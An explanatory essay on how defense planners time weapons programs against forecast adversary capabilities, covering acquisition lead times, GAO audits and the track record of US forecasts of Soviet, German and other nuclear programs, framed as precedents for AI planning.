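# Defense threat projections and acquisition lead times as precedents for AI planning

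## What does it mean to time a defense program by an adversary's expected capability?

Threat projection is the branch of defense planning in which analysts forecast what weapons an adversary will have and when. Planners depend on it because weapons take years to design, test and build. A government that starts work on a defense only after it sees an adversary's missiles in place will get that defense years too late, so it has to start while the threat is still a forecast.

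Starting a defense program too early can also waste money. In the fall of 1959 the US Army proposed to deploy Nike-Zeus, an early system for shooting down ballistic missiles, at a cost of $13 to $14 billion. President Eisenhower refused to go beyond testing. Seven years later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* judged that most of the system would have had to be replaced with newer missiles and radars almost before it came into operation.

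AI has drawn fresh attention to these cases. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin treats American forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb as a simpler version of the problem of forecasting artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The *threat date* is the date by which forecasters expect an adversary, or a technology, to have a given capability. The *lead time* of a program is the time from the decision to start it to the day its product is ready for use. The *slack* is the threat date minus the program's delivery date. If the slack is negative, the program arrives late.

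"Ready for use" is ambiguous, but planners commonly take it to mean *initial operational capability* (IOC), the point at which trained forces can use the first units of a weapon. McNamara's memorandum concerned Nike-X, the successor to Nike-Zeus. On his schedule, a decision in January 1967 would have brought IOC in fiscal year 1971 (July 1970 to June 1971), a lead time of three and a half to four and a half years. But the lighter version, with short-range interceptors around 25 cities, would not have been complete until fiscal 1974, and the heavier version, for 50 cities, not until fiscal 1975. A planner who measures slack to IOC may therefore count some cities as protected years before they are.

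The threat date usually comes from an intelligence estimate. In the United States the most formal kind is the *National Intelligence Estimate* (NIE), a judgment that the intelligence agencies agree on, with dissents recorded. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the idea of a "national" estimate to Pearl Harbor, which officials blamed on the agencies' failure to share what they knew. The heads of the agencies approve the text together. The National Foreign Intelligence Board's *Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2002), for instance, was issued under the authority of the Director of Central Intelligence. The agencies do not always agree. In 1966 they still disputed whether a chain of launchers across the northwestern Soviet Union was meant to shoot down bombers or missiles.

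Estimates of this kind often contain a *force projection*, which gives the number of weapons of each kind that an adversary is expected to have in each future year. The projection McNamara used put the Soviet Union at 800 to 1,100 operational ICBMs (intercontinental ballistic missiles, with a range above about 5,500 km) by mid-1971. He expected the upper end if Moscow chose to match American numbers and the lower end if it preferred better missiles. Much of the uncertainty therefore came from a choice the Soviet leadership had not yet made.

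*Warning time* is the interval between the first evidence that a capability is coming and the threat date. Whenever lead time is longer than warning time, a planner who waits for evidence will be late. McNamara thought that if the Soviets began at once on missiles with several separately aimed warheads, they could have them in operation by about 1971–72, and that the United States would probably detect the tests some two years earlier. A defense with Nike-X's lead time, begun on the day of detection, would have reached IOC one and a half to two and a half years late. Warning time may also be shorter than two years. In *Statement for the Record to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security*, Walpole (2000), then the national intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programs, warned that a country with a space launch vehicle could convert it into an ICBM with little or no chance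 of detection before the first flight test.

### The timing rule

Call the start of the program *s*, its lead time *L* and the threat date *T*. The program is in time if

*s* + *L* ≤ *T*,

which makes *T* − *L* the latest safe start.

McNamara reasoned this way about China in 1967. In January he held that China would take longer to build an offense than the United States would take to build a defense, so the decision "need not be made this year". The latest safe start, *T* − *L*, was still after 1967. By September he expected China to have an initial ICBM capability in the early 1970s, and he announced that "the time will shortly be right" to begin production. If "early 1970s" means 1972 and the lead time is four years, the latest safe start is 1968. In *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*, a *Washington Post* report, Wilson (1967) attributed the change of timetable to China's nuclear progress,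 which the rule takes into account, coupled with political pressures, which it does not.

The rule also treats the threat as fixed, but an adversary may respond to the program, so a defense can arrive on schedule and still achieve little. McNamara estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill 100 million Americans without Nike-X and 15 million with the lighter version in place, if the Soviets did not respond to it. If they responded by adding 200 mobile missiles, the estimate rose to 90 million.

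### When the threat date is uncertain

Nobody knows *T*. The most a forecaster can offer is a spread of dates with some probability on each, and the question for the planner becomes how likely the program is to be late:

risk of being late = P(*T* < *s* + *L*).

Suppose the threat date is equally likely to fall at any point in the eight years from 2034 to 2042, and a ten-year program starts in 2026. The program delivers in 2036, two years into that period, so the risk of being late is 2/8, or 25%. If the program slips by three years, it delivers in 2039, five years into the period, and the risk rises to 5/8, or 62.5%.

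From the first day, there was a one-in-four chance that the threat would arrive before the defense. A planner who looked only at the middle of the forecast, 2038, would have seen two years of slack and might have called the program safe. The lead time is also a forecast. If the planner thinks on-time delivery and a three-year slip are equally likely, the risk at the start is the average of the risks in those two cases, about 44%.

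The same calculation can also give the latest start date for a chosen level of risk. A government willing to accept a 10% risk needs delivery by late 2034, so it must start a ten-year program by late 2024, more than a year before this one began. If it has missed that date, it must cut the lead time to under nine years or accept more risk.

How much risk to accept depends on the harm from being late and the cost of starting early. Inside the eight-year window, each year of delay adds 12.5 percentage points to the risk of being late. Starting a year sooner is therefore worth the money if the harm from being late would be more than eight times the cost of the earlier start. A force whose failure could mean the loss of the country easily meets that condition. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, said that in sizing the American retaliatory force "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible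 case", in the adversary's intentions as well as its capabilities. This is *worst-case planning*, which means sizing or timing a program by the most dangerous plausible forecast instead of the most likely one. In the invented example, it means planning for 2034 instead of 2038. The case for an early start is much weaker for a city defense that newer technology might soon make obsolete, as had happened with Nike-Zeus.

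### Earliest, most probable, could and likely

Planners usually receive a forecast as a single phrase rather than a full spread of probabilities, and people often treat quite different phrases as if they gave the same date.

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman two dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" was mid-1950, and the most probable date was mid-1953. An earliest possible date assumes that everything goes right for the adversary. The most probable date is the peak of the distribution, and a good part of the probability may lie before it. A planner who treats that date as a deadline is accepting, perhaps without noticing, the risk that the adversary will have the weapon sooner.

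An estimate of what a country could do assumes that it decides to try, and sometimes that it gets help, while an estimate of what it is likely to do must also account for the chance that it never tries. The CIA's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the public summary of an NIE, contains both kinds. Analysts thought that if Iraq bought a complete long-range missile from North Korea, it could be ready to launch within months. If it bought only the engines, it could test an ICBM by the middle of the next decade, and if it worked alone, it would probably need until the end of that decade. The analysts disagreed on whether Iraq was likely to test such a missile at all by 2015.

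They also disagreed about how likely Iran was to test a missile able to threaten the United States. They judged that Iran could test an ICBM with a payload of several hundred kilograms in the second half of the 2000s. Some thought a test of a missile able to reach that threshold was likely before 2010, others thought it more likely than not only by 2015, and a third group thought it less likely than not for the whole period. The table applies a hypothetical lead time of five years to the Soviet and Iranian forecasts, with 2006 as the start of the second half of the 2000s.

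| Kind of statement | Forecast | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible date | Soviet bomb by mid-1950 | mid-1945 |
| Most probable date | Soviet bomb by mid-1953 | mid-1948 |
| Could | Iranian ICBM test from 2006 | 2001 |
| Likely, most worried analysts | Iranian ICBM test before 2010 | 2005 |
| Likely, middle group | Better than even chance of a test by 2015 | 2010 |
| Likely, least worried analysts | Less than even chance of a test by 2015 | none before 2010 |

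To be ready by the most probable date for the Soviet bomb, a defense program had to start at about the time the memorandum reached Truman, and to be ready by the earliest date, it had to start three years before that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb before even the earliest date, in August 1949, five days after the CIA had last repeated the forecast. For Iran, depending on which phrase planners choose, the start moves by four years or more, or there is no reason to start.

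Walpole explained that intelligence reports before 1999 had concentrated on the scenarios analysts judged most likely, while a 1998 commission under Donald Rumsfeld had looked only at what countries could do. His team decided that an honest analysis needed both. According to the CIA summary, some of the analysts who worked on it thought that the prominence of "could" lent credence to missiles that might prove implausible. The Carnegie Endowment (1999), a research institute, objected that the projections set aside any major political or economic change, and so might overestimate the threat from poorer countries and underestimate the danger from existing arsenals. The CIA replied, in effect, that nobody can project politics fifteen years out, noting that Iraq had shared common interests with the United States fifteen years earlier.

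Both objections have force, because a statement that an adversary "could" have a weapon by some date can't be used in the risk formula until someone estimates the probability that the adversary will build it. A planner who considers only the "could" implicitly assumes that it will. If there is instead a 40% chance that the adversary never builds the weapon, the risk of being late in the invented example drops from 25% to 15%, and the risk after the three-year slip drops from 62.5% to 37.5%.

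All of these phrases are also ambiguous about which event the date refers to. In Gordin's account, most people who forecast the Soviet bomb never made clear whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a weapon that could reach the United States. Walpole's team did specify the event that marked a missile threat, but changed it from deployment to the first successful flight test, reasoning that a country with one or two missiles could already make threats with them. By his account, this change alone moved the projected threats a few years earlier. Anyone who compared the 1999 dates with older ones without knowing of the change would have thought that the adversaries had sped up.

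### Errors of date and errors of quantity

A forecast can correctly predict when a weapon will first appear but underestimate how many will follow. In November 1965, a National Intelligence Estimate projected that the Soviets would have 300 to 360 ICBMs of their two newest types by mid-1968. McNamara reported that a year later the projection for the same date had risen to between 450 and 540, an increase of 50 percent at both ends of the range, although the threat date had not changed. The new figure was still within the "higher than expected" case on which he had based the American program, so in this instance worst-case planning had covered the error.

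An error in the expected number of missiles is often easier to correct than an error in timing, because a government can order more interceptors once a production line is running but cannot start the program earlier. This holds only while the defense can keep up as the adversary adds missiles. McNamara thought a limited defense might hold American deaths from a Chinese missile attack in the mid-1970s to zero if China had no more than 25 missiles, but only to below two million if it had 75.

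An error about the date also causes an error about quantity, because an adversary that starts producing earlier will have produced more by any later date. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if it had its first in 1953, and at most 50 if it had its first in 1950. A three-year error in the date would therefore have changed the maximum by a factor of 2.5. The "missile gap" of the 1960 election was a mistake about quantity alone. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled finding within weeks of taking office that the gap was real but in America's favor.

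A weapon's performance can surprise analysts even when its timing and quantity do not. In 1994, American analysts projected when North Korea would demonstrate that it could build a booster with intercontinental range. The launch in August 1998 came roughly on that schedule, but the rocket had a third stage that nobody had foreseen. Walpole concluded that the timing of a threat is easier to forecast than the weapon's design or performance. He was assessing his own colleagues' forecasts, and he said they had also expected North Korea to begin flight-testing these missiles years before it did.

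## How long do weapons programs take, and how do threat estimates enter their schedules?

The timing rule treats the threat date and the lead time as separate numbers. In a real program, the lead time also determines how far ahead analysts have to forecast, because a weapon must work against the threats it faces when it enters service and for years afterwards. For a typical major American program, analysts must now forecast more than twenty years ahead.

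### From requirement to first units

A major program begins with a requirement, a written account of something the forces need to do but cannot yet do. Officials then review the program at three milestones. They approve a concept and let engineers mature the technology at Milestone A, approve full development at Milestone B, and approve production at Milestone C. The first units go through operational testing before the program reaches initial operational capability (IOC).

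The threat estimate enters the schedule before Milestone A. For years it was a System Threat Assessment Report, which assessed foreign threats to one weapon. These reports drew on broader studies that projected foreign capabilities 20 years ahead, according to *Defense Intelligence* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress.

Officials told the auditors that the reports had usually arrived after the Pentagon had approved the requirement and well after design work had begun. The reports could run to several hundred pages and take nine months to write. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that as much as 80 percent of their content was repetitive and not specific to any program. Program managers mostly treated them as a formality to complete before the next milestone.

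The agency has since replaced them with the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. Analysts assemble a VOLT from a shared library of modules, each on one category of threat, such as fighter aircraft, and explain why each module matters to the program. When new intelligence comes in, they can update a module instead of rewriting every report that uses it. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) requires a VOLT for programs on the standard route for major weapons.

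The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) also requires program staff to design and test a weapon against the threat they expect at least ten years after initial operational capability (IOC). Otherwise the weapon could meet its requirement on its first day in service and fall behind the threat soon afterwards.

### Critical intelligence parameters

A threat report describes many foreign weapons, and most changes to them will not matter to a given program. Program staff and analysts therefore identify *critical intelligence parameters*, the levels of adversary performance at which the new weapon might no longer do its job.

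In an invented example, the designers of a radar aircraft plan for it to fly 300 km from enemy air defenses, assuming that no enemy missile will reach beyond 250 km. They make 250 km a critical parameter, and analysts watch for any missile that exceeds it. If one appears, the parameter is "breached". The intelligence center notifies the program, and the program manager has to call a review board to decide on a response. The program might revise the requirement or plan an upgrade, or the Pentagon might start a new program.

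Each critical parameter has its own threat date. In the example, it is the day an enemy missile's range first exceeds 250 km. If that day comes before IOC, the slack is negative and the aircraft is outdated before it enters service. The Department of Defense tells the services to compare these dates with program schedules, and to plan and fund upgrades before a breach occurs.

This system has two weaknesses. It covers only the dangers that staff thought to list, so a new kind of weapon might not trigger a breach. It also relies on analysts spotting a breach early enough to leave time for an upgrade.

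### Measured lead times

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the average time from program start to initial operational capability (IOC) at just over 12 years, up from almost 12 the year before. The assessment covers the Pentagon's 75 major defense acquisition programs, broadly those that will cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy.

GAO averages the number of months between program start and initial operational capability, using the planned date for programs that have not reached it. Program start is usually Milestone B, so for most programs the average leaves out the years officials spent on the requirement and the concept.

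| Status of program | Programs | Average time to IOC |
|---|---|---|
| Has reached IOC | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Has a planned IOC date | 17 | 149 months (12.4 years) |
| Has no reported date, or a classified one | 15 | not counted |

The headline figure of just over 12 years matches the figure for programs that have yet to deliver. Pooling all 60 programs with dates would give about 137 months, or 11.4 years.

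Some of the programs missing from the average are probably among the slowest. Six have no IOC date because they are working out a new one, most of them after long delays. GAO also leaves out classified programs and everything run by the Missile Defense Agency, which does not set the long-term cost and schedule baselines that auditors need to measure progress, so the average can't be used to judge lead times for missile defense.

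Planned dates also tend to slip. In the past year only two programs officially delayed IOC by about a year or more, but eight others postponed steps that must come first, such as operational testing, without moving the IOC date. The Navy's data show IOC for the Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine delayed by six months, although the program estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. GAO expects the 12-year average to rise.

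Some programs never deliver. The Army canceled the M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate program from 20 ships to two after more than five years. A new ground control system for GPS satellites had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. GAO attributed all three outcomes to development problems that had badly delayed the programs. A planner who uses 12 years as the lead time leaves out the chance that a program will never produce a weapon.

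### Why long programs need long forecasts

The ten-year rule makes the length of the forecast easy to calculate. If a program has a lead time of *L* years, analysts at program start must look ahead

*H* = *L* + 10 years.

With a lead time of 12 years, a program that starts in 2026 reaches initial operational capability in 2038, and its designers need to know what the threat will be ten years later, in 2048. That is a 22-year forecast, two years longer than the projections GAO described in 2016. A 22-year forecast for 2026 would have been made in 2004, long before small attack drones became one of the main weapons in Ukraine.

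A delay makes the forecasting problem worse. If the program slips by three years, the weapon has to cope with the threat of 2051, but the requirement may still rest on the original estimate. GAO found that the Pentagon typically fixes a program's requirements, cost and schedule before design begins, and so risks delivering expensive weapons that are already obsolete. Officials can reopen the requirement when the threat changes, but redesign delays IOC again and makes the target year even later.

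The Air Force's attempt to replace its JSTARS radar aircraft shows how a changed threat can end a program. JSTARS, a fleet of converted airliners, tracked ground vehicles from well behind the front, and the Air Force wanted smaller jets to do the same job. In 2016, program officials told GAO that their System Threat Assessment Report was too general to use. The Defense Intelligence Agency had by then tested the VOLT on the program, producing one in three months.

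In its February 2018 budget request, the Air Force asked to cancel the new aircraft. Its leaders argued that a large radar plane would not survive against the long-range air defenses that Russia and China were fielding. The original plan depended on the radar being able to cover the battlefield from a safe distance, and longer-range missiles had undermined that assumption. Congress agreed to the cancellation later that year. The Air Force turned instead to a plan for combining data from many sensors. It kept flying the old aircraft, which were no safer, until 2023.

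Outsiders cannot tell whether a formal breach led to the decision, because the Pentagon tracks critical parameters on classified networks. The decision came before the Air Force had chosen a company to build the jets, so the service lost several years of planning but avoided buying a fleet it couldn't use in the wars it most feared.

### Shorter and incremental programs

Building weapons faster reduces the need for long forecasts. Since 2018 the Pentagon has used a rapid route called the *middle tier of acquisition*, which gives a program five years to deploy a system or produce a prototype that works in the field. Under the ten-year rule, cutting the lead time from 12 years to five shortens the forecast from 22 years to 15. The forecast is still long because the weapon has to stay useful after it arrives.

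Incremental acquisition is meant to shorten that part as well. A program first delivers a *minimum viable product*, a basic version that is already useful, and then improves it in later rounds. Each round can use a newer threat estimate, so the first version doesn't need to anticipate everything the adversary might do over the next two decades. GAO has found that leading commercial companies develop complex products this way. Only 16 of the 48 weapons programs GAO questioned in its latest review had built, or planned to build, a minimum viable product that fully met GAO's criteria.

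The rapid route has a poor record so far. GAO examined 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, and 18 of them began with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of the eight need to develop their technologies further before they can deliver anything usable. The Navy's air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile left the route without delivering a capability. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber moved from the rapid route to the standard one and is now expected to take 14 years in all, longer than the average major program.

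The F-15EX fighter did much better, reaching full-rate production within five years. GAO credits the mature technology the program started with. It has recommended that the Pentagon admit only mature technologies to the rapid route or develop the others separately, and the Pentagon agreed. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, and most of the slow work was done before the five years began. Making a program wait until its technology is ready shortens its official lead time, but may not shorten the time from first idea to usable weapon.

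Incremental development also suits some weapons better than others. Engineers can update software every few months, but the size of a submarine's hull limits what the navy can fit inside for decades. Decisions like hull size still require a long-range forecast.

A faster program may also get less intelligence support. The Department of Defense's guidebook does not require a VOLT for every program on the rapid route, but says one can be valuable if the intelligence agencies can produce it. Analysts can write a less formal assessment instead. A forecast that looks fewer years ahead should be more accurate, but fewer people may have checked it.

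### The reforms of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of defense acquisition. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, published the resulting plan, the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, in November 2025. Its first aim is to field technology faster than adversaries do. It tells officials to accept more risk and to prefer equipment that arrives sooner, even if it does not meet every requirement. Managers of groups of related weapons are to have more freedom to move money between programs and change a weapon's features. Congress added its own reforms in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

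The strategy would also remove one of the points at which a threat forecast enters a program. The Pentagon has traditionally carried out an "analysis of alternatives" before choosing a design, and under the 2020 rules this study must compare the options with the threat expected ten years after IOC. The strategy calls such studies redundant and excessive, and would replace them with experiments and demonstrations of existing or emerging technology. An experiment can show whether a weapon works today, but not whether it will work against the missiles of 2048. That limitation may not matter much for a weapon that takes two years to build and is cheap to replace, but it matters a great deal for a bomber or a submarine.

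It is too early to judge the reforms' results. The U.S. Air Force (2026) reported in January that its department was implementing the new system. Most of the program data in GAO's July assessment date from September 2025, two months before the strategy came out, so the 12-year average is a baseline for measuring the reforms. In June 2026 GAO noted that acquisition policy still did not make incremental development a founding principle for all weapons programs.

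There are reasons to doubt the new strategy. GAO's 2024 and 2025 assessments found that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same goal. The strategy also relies on skilled acquisition staff, but most programs in the GAO survey reported workforce problems, and most were not replacing people who had left.

### Planning without a named enemy

Capabilities-based planning tries to reduce the need for forecasts about particular adversaries. During the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces mainly for two regional wars at nearly the same time, usually with Iraq and North Korea in mind. The 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy document that Congress then required every four years, moved away from this approach. It said the United States could not know which country or group it would have to fight but could anticipate how an opponent might fight, and should build forces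 to counter those methods.

A planner working this way might start from the need to shoot down a small number of long-range missiles, whoever launches them. If no existing system can do that, there is a "capability gap" and a case for a new program. This approach protects the plan from some large errors because it depends less on guessing choices an adversary has yet to make. McNamara had to make such guesses about Soviet missile numbers.

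But without a threat date, planners can't work out the latest date they can safely start work. Every gap looks worth closing, and the method doesn't show which are urgent, so the order of work may end up depending on budgets and on which military service argues best. As with forecasts of what an adversary "could" do, planners who prepare for every possible attack will pay for defenses against many that never come.

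Capabilities-based planning still requires forecasting. Planners have to decide how fast incoming missiles will be, how many will arrive together and what decoys they will carry, and they base those assumptions on estimates of what real countries are building. Nineteen years after the 2001 review, the Department of Defense still required every statement of a needed capability to describe the threat expected through at least ten years after initial operational capability (IOC). In practice, the Pentagon has used capabilities-based planning to decide what kinds of weapons it needs, and has continued to rely on threat projections to decide how good they have to be.

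## How accurate have forecasts of a first nuclear weapon been?

Forecasts of a country's first nuclear weapon are easier to check than forecasts of the threat in 2048, because a first test has an exact date and the archives often hold earlier estimates. American analysts put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb almost four years too late. A few years earlier, fear of a German bomb had driven the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, but Germany never built one. Scholars who have counted such errors across many countries still disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common.

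### The Soviet bomb

American analysts made their first formal forecast of the Soviet bomb on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a wider paper on Soviet weapons. They worked in the Office of Reports and Estimates, which soon became part of the new CIA. They expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953 and a stockpile by 1956. They warned that any estimate ten years ahead was at best "educated guesswork".

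The table gives the forecasts that followed, as Steury and Burr (2009) report them from declassified documents.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | none given, but the range ended in 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one method to make bomb fuel | mid-1953 |
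| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. The 1946 estimate had given a four-year range, and its midpoint, the end of 1951, was 28 months too late. The 1948 estimate replaced the range with a single most probable date, which was 46 months too late. On 20 September 1949, the office produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later.

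The Soviets also built a bomb before every earliest possible date the analysts had given, which should almost never happen. It happened because the analysts were too confident that they knew what was holding the Soviets back.

Some people with more authority made worse forecasts. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman thought they never would.

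### The American clock and the uranium shortage

Soviet security left the analysts with little direct evidence, so they based their projections on the pace of the American project. In June 1947, for example, they believed that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The first American test came 31 months after that, in July 1945. Counting 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, which their estimate called the "absolute lower limit".

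Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to Soviet progress because it left out what the Soviets learned from published American reports, spies and German scientists, as well as the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Yet the Soviets took about as long as the Americans had to get from a first reactor to a bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The Soviets' advantages may have roughly offset their poorer ore and war-damaged industry. The analysts dated the start of this period six months too late, and made a much larger mistake by assuming that the Soviets would move more slowly than the Americans had.

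Their main reason was the Soviet Union's apparent shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, some of it at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only one or two percent. Western governments also restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, which missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were already mining by 1946.

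In the summer of 1948, new evidence suggested that the reserves were larger than the surveys had shown. The office raised its estimate of how fast a Soviet stockpile could grow but did not change its forecast date for the first bomb.

The shortage alone does not explain the choice of 1953. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also relied mainly on the scarcity of uranium, but in July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. If the committee meant this as the likely date rather than the earliest possible one, its forecast was off by about 16 months, compared with 46 for the CIA's.

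Espionage does not fully explain the error either. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Subtracting two years from the CIA's most probable date gives mid-1951, which is still almost two years late. The analysts made no allowance for spying, and in July 1950 they still believed it had not helped the Soviets, although Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, was already in prison for passing its secrets to Moscow.

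### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The office had evidence that the Soviet program was larger than a uranium shortage would allow. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kg of distilled calcium a day. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year.

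Very pure calcium can separate uranium metal from ore, and no other industry needed so much of it. In July 1947, shipping papers showed three rail cars of it leaving for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German scientists were producing uranium for the Soviets. The CIA tested samples and found them suitable for this. Wartime aerial photographs of the works matched the engineer's production figures.

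Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and inferred that they were building two plutonium reactors. Their estimate of Soviet uranium was 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in the ground. At 60 tons a month, the uranium in the ground would last about three years. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not sustain a program of that size and that it was probably going badly, though they could have concluded instead that their estimate of the reserves was too low.

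Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained as physicists and engineers trusted survey data more than reports from a secret source. He also thinks the office may have paid too little attention. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 but devoted none to the Soviet bomb. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the uranium estimates had rested entirely on prewar geology.

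The analysts had two good but conflicting sources. They could have kept both and given a wider range of dates, without deciding whether to believe their informant. Instead, they chose one and treated the matter as settled.

### What the surprise changed

The United States found out about the test only because it had prepared to detect one long before the forecast date. Officials such as Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and in September 1947 the Army told its air force to build a detection system. An interim network was working routinely by the spring of 1949, four years before the most probable date in the forecast but only a few months before the actual test. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters.

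In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". The chairman then read the mid-1953 date aloud, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter could defend himself because the forecast gave two dates. The test came about ten months before the earliest possible date and almost four years before the most probable one.

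The end of the American monopoly quickly affected weapons programs. The hydrogen bomb had been a low priority before the Soviet test. Afterwards, Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller argued that the Soviets might build one first. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program, but on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to proceed. The Soviet test also helped bring about NSC-68, the April 1950 policy paper that called for a huge military build-up. Other things also influenced the hydrogen bomb decision, including the news of Fuchs's confession, which had just reached Washington. But a better forecast would have given officials a year or two to debate the bomb, instead of the four months between Truman's announcement of the Soviet test and his order.

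Some analysts then overestimated Soviet capability. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States. According to Burr, the Soviets still had very few deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and began large-scale production only in 1953. Earlier forecasts had mistakenly put the first test at about the time the Soviets began building a substantial arsenal.

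### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb produced the opposite error. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany appeared to be taking an interest. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the year before, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and it controlled the uranium mines of Czechoslovakia. The United States later spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project.

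Germany never attempted anything comparable. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The group led by Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, so it is hard to accept Steury's claim that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

American intelligence eventually concluded that the Germans were well behind, as War on the Rocks notes in its review of Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies*. Houghton asked why the United States judged Germany's progress correctly but misjudged the Soviet Union's five years later. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that the key difference was that Groves ran the effort against Germany centrally. This may be part of the answer, but two cases cannot prove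 it, and access was another important difference. Allied troops overran Germany, so American scientists could read its physicists' papers and question them in person, which nobody could do at Elektrostal in the Soviet Union.

The United States started the Manhattan Project because of a forecast that Germany might build a nuclear weapon. In November 1944, American scientists found convincing evidence that Germany was not close to having one, but this came too late to change the program, which was months from finishing. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

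The decision to start the American bomb program was still sound given what officials knew in 1941 and 1942, because facing a German bomb without an American one would have been far worse than spending the money too early.

### Counting the errors

The Soviet and German cases are famous partly because they were dramatic, so they cannot show how often forecasts fail. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery tried to find out by reviewing American estimates of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. He found that the United States had overestimated the country's nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Koch reported his results in *Weapons grade* in 2010, and Montgomery published the study with Adam Mount in 2014.

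*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on the same question, also covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It finds that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. Both accounts give policy as the main cause. In Montgomery's view, American warnings about North Korea became more dire when relations worsened in the early 2000s because the estimates followed the policy.

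A forecast that looks like an overestimate can look quite different later, as happened with North Korea. When Koch wrote, Montgomery doubted that the country had a developed program to enrich uranium. In November 2010, the North Koreans showed visiting American scientists a hall containing what they said were 2,000 centrifuges.

Alex Bollfrass reported almost the reverse in Good Authority in 2018, after comparing American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his count, the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He treated the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 as a major exception.

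Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. Montgomery gave each country one overall verdict and looked only at countries thought to have wanted a bomb. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, many of which described what a country had at the time. Describing an existing reactor correctly is much easier than predicting the date of a test five years away. An agency that was right about a country in nine reports out of ten, but missed the country's first test in the tenth, could score very differently in the two studies.

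Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) evaluates nearly 200 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 on a narrower question, whether countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Each judgment covered the period the analysts named, or ten years if they named none. It counted as correct if they gave an event better than even odds and it happened within that period, or gave it less than even odds and it did not. Nearly 80 percent of the judgments were correct.

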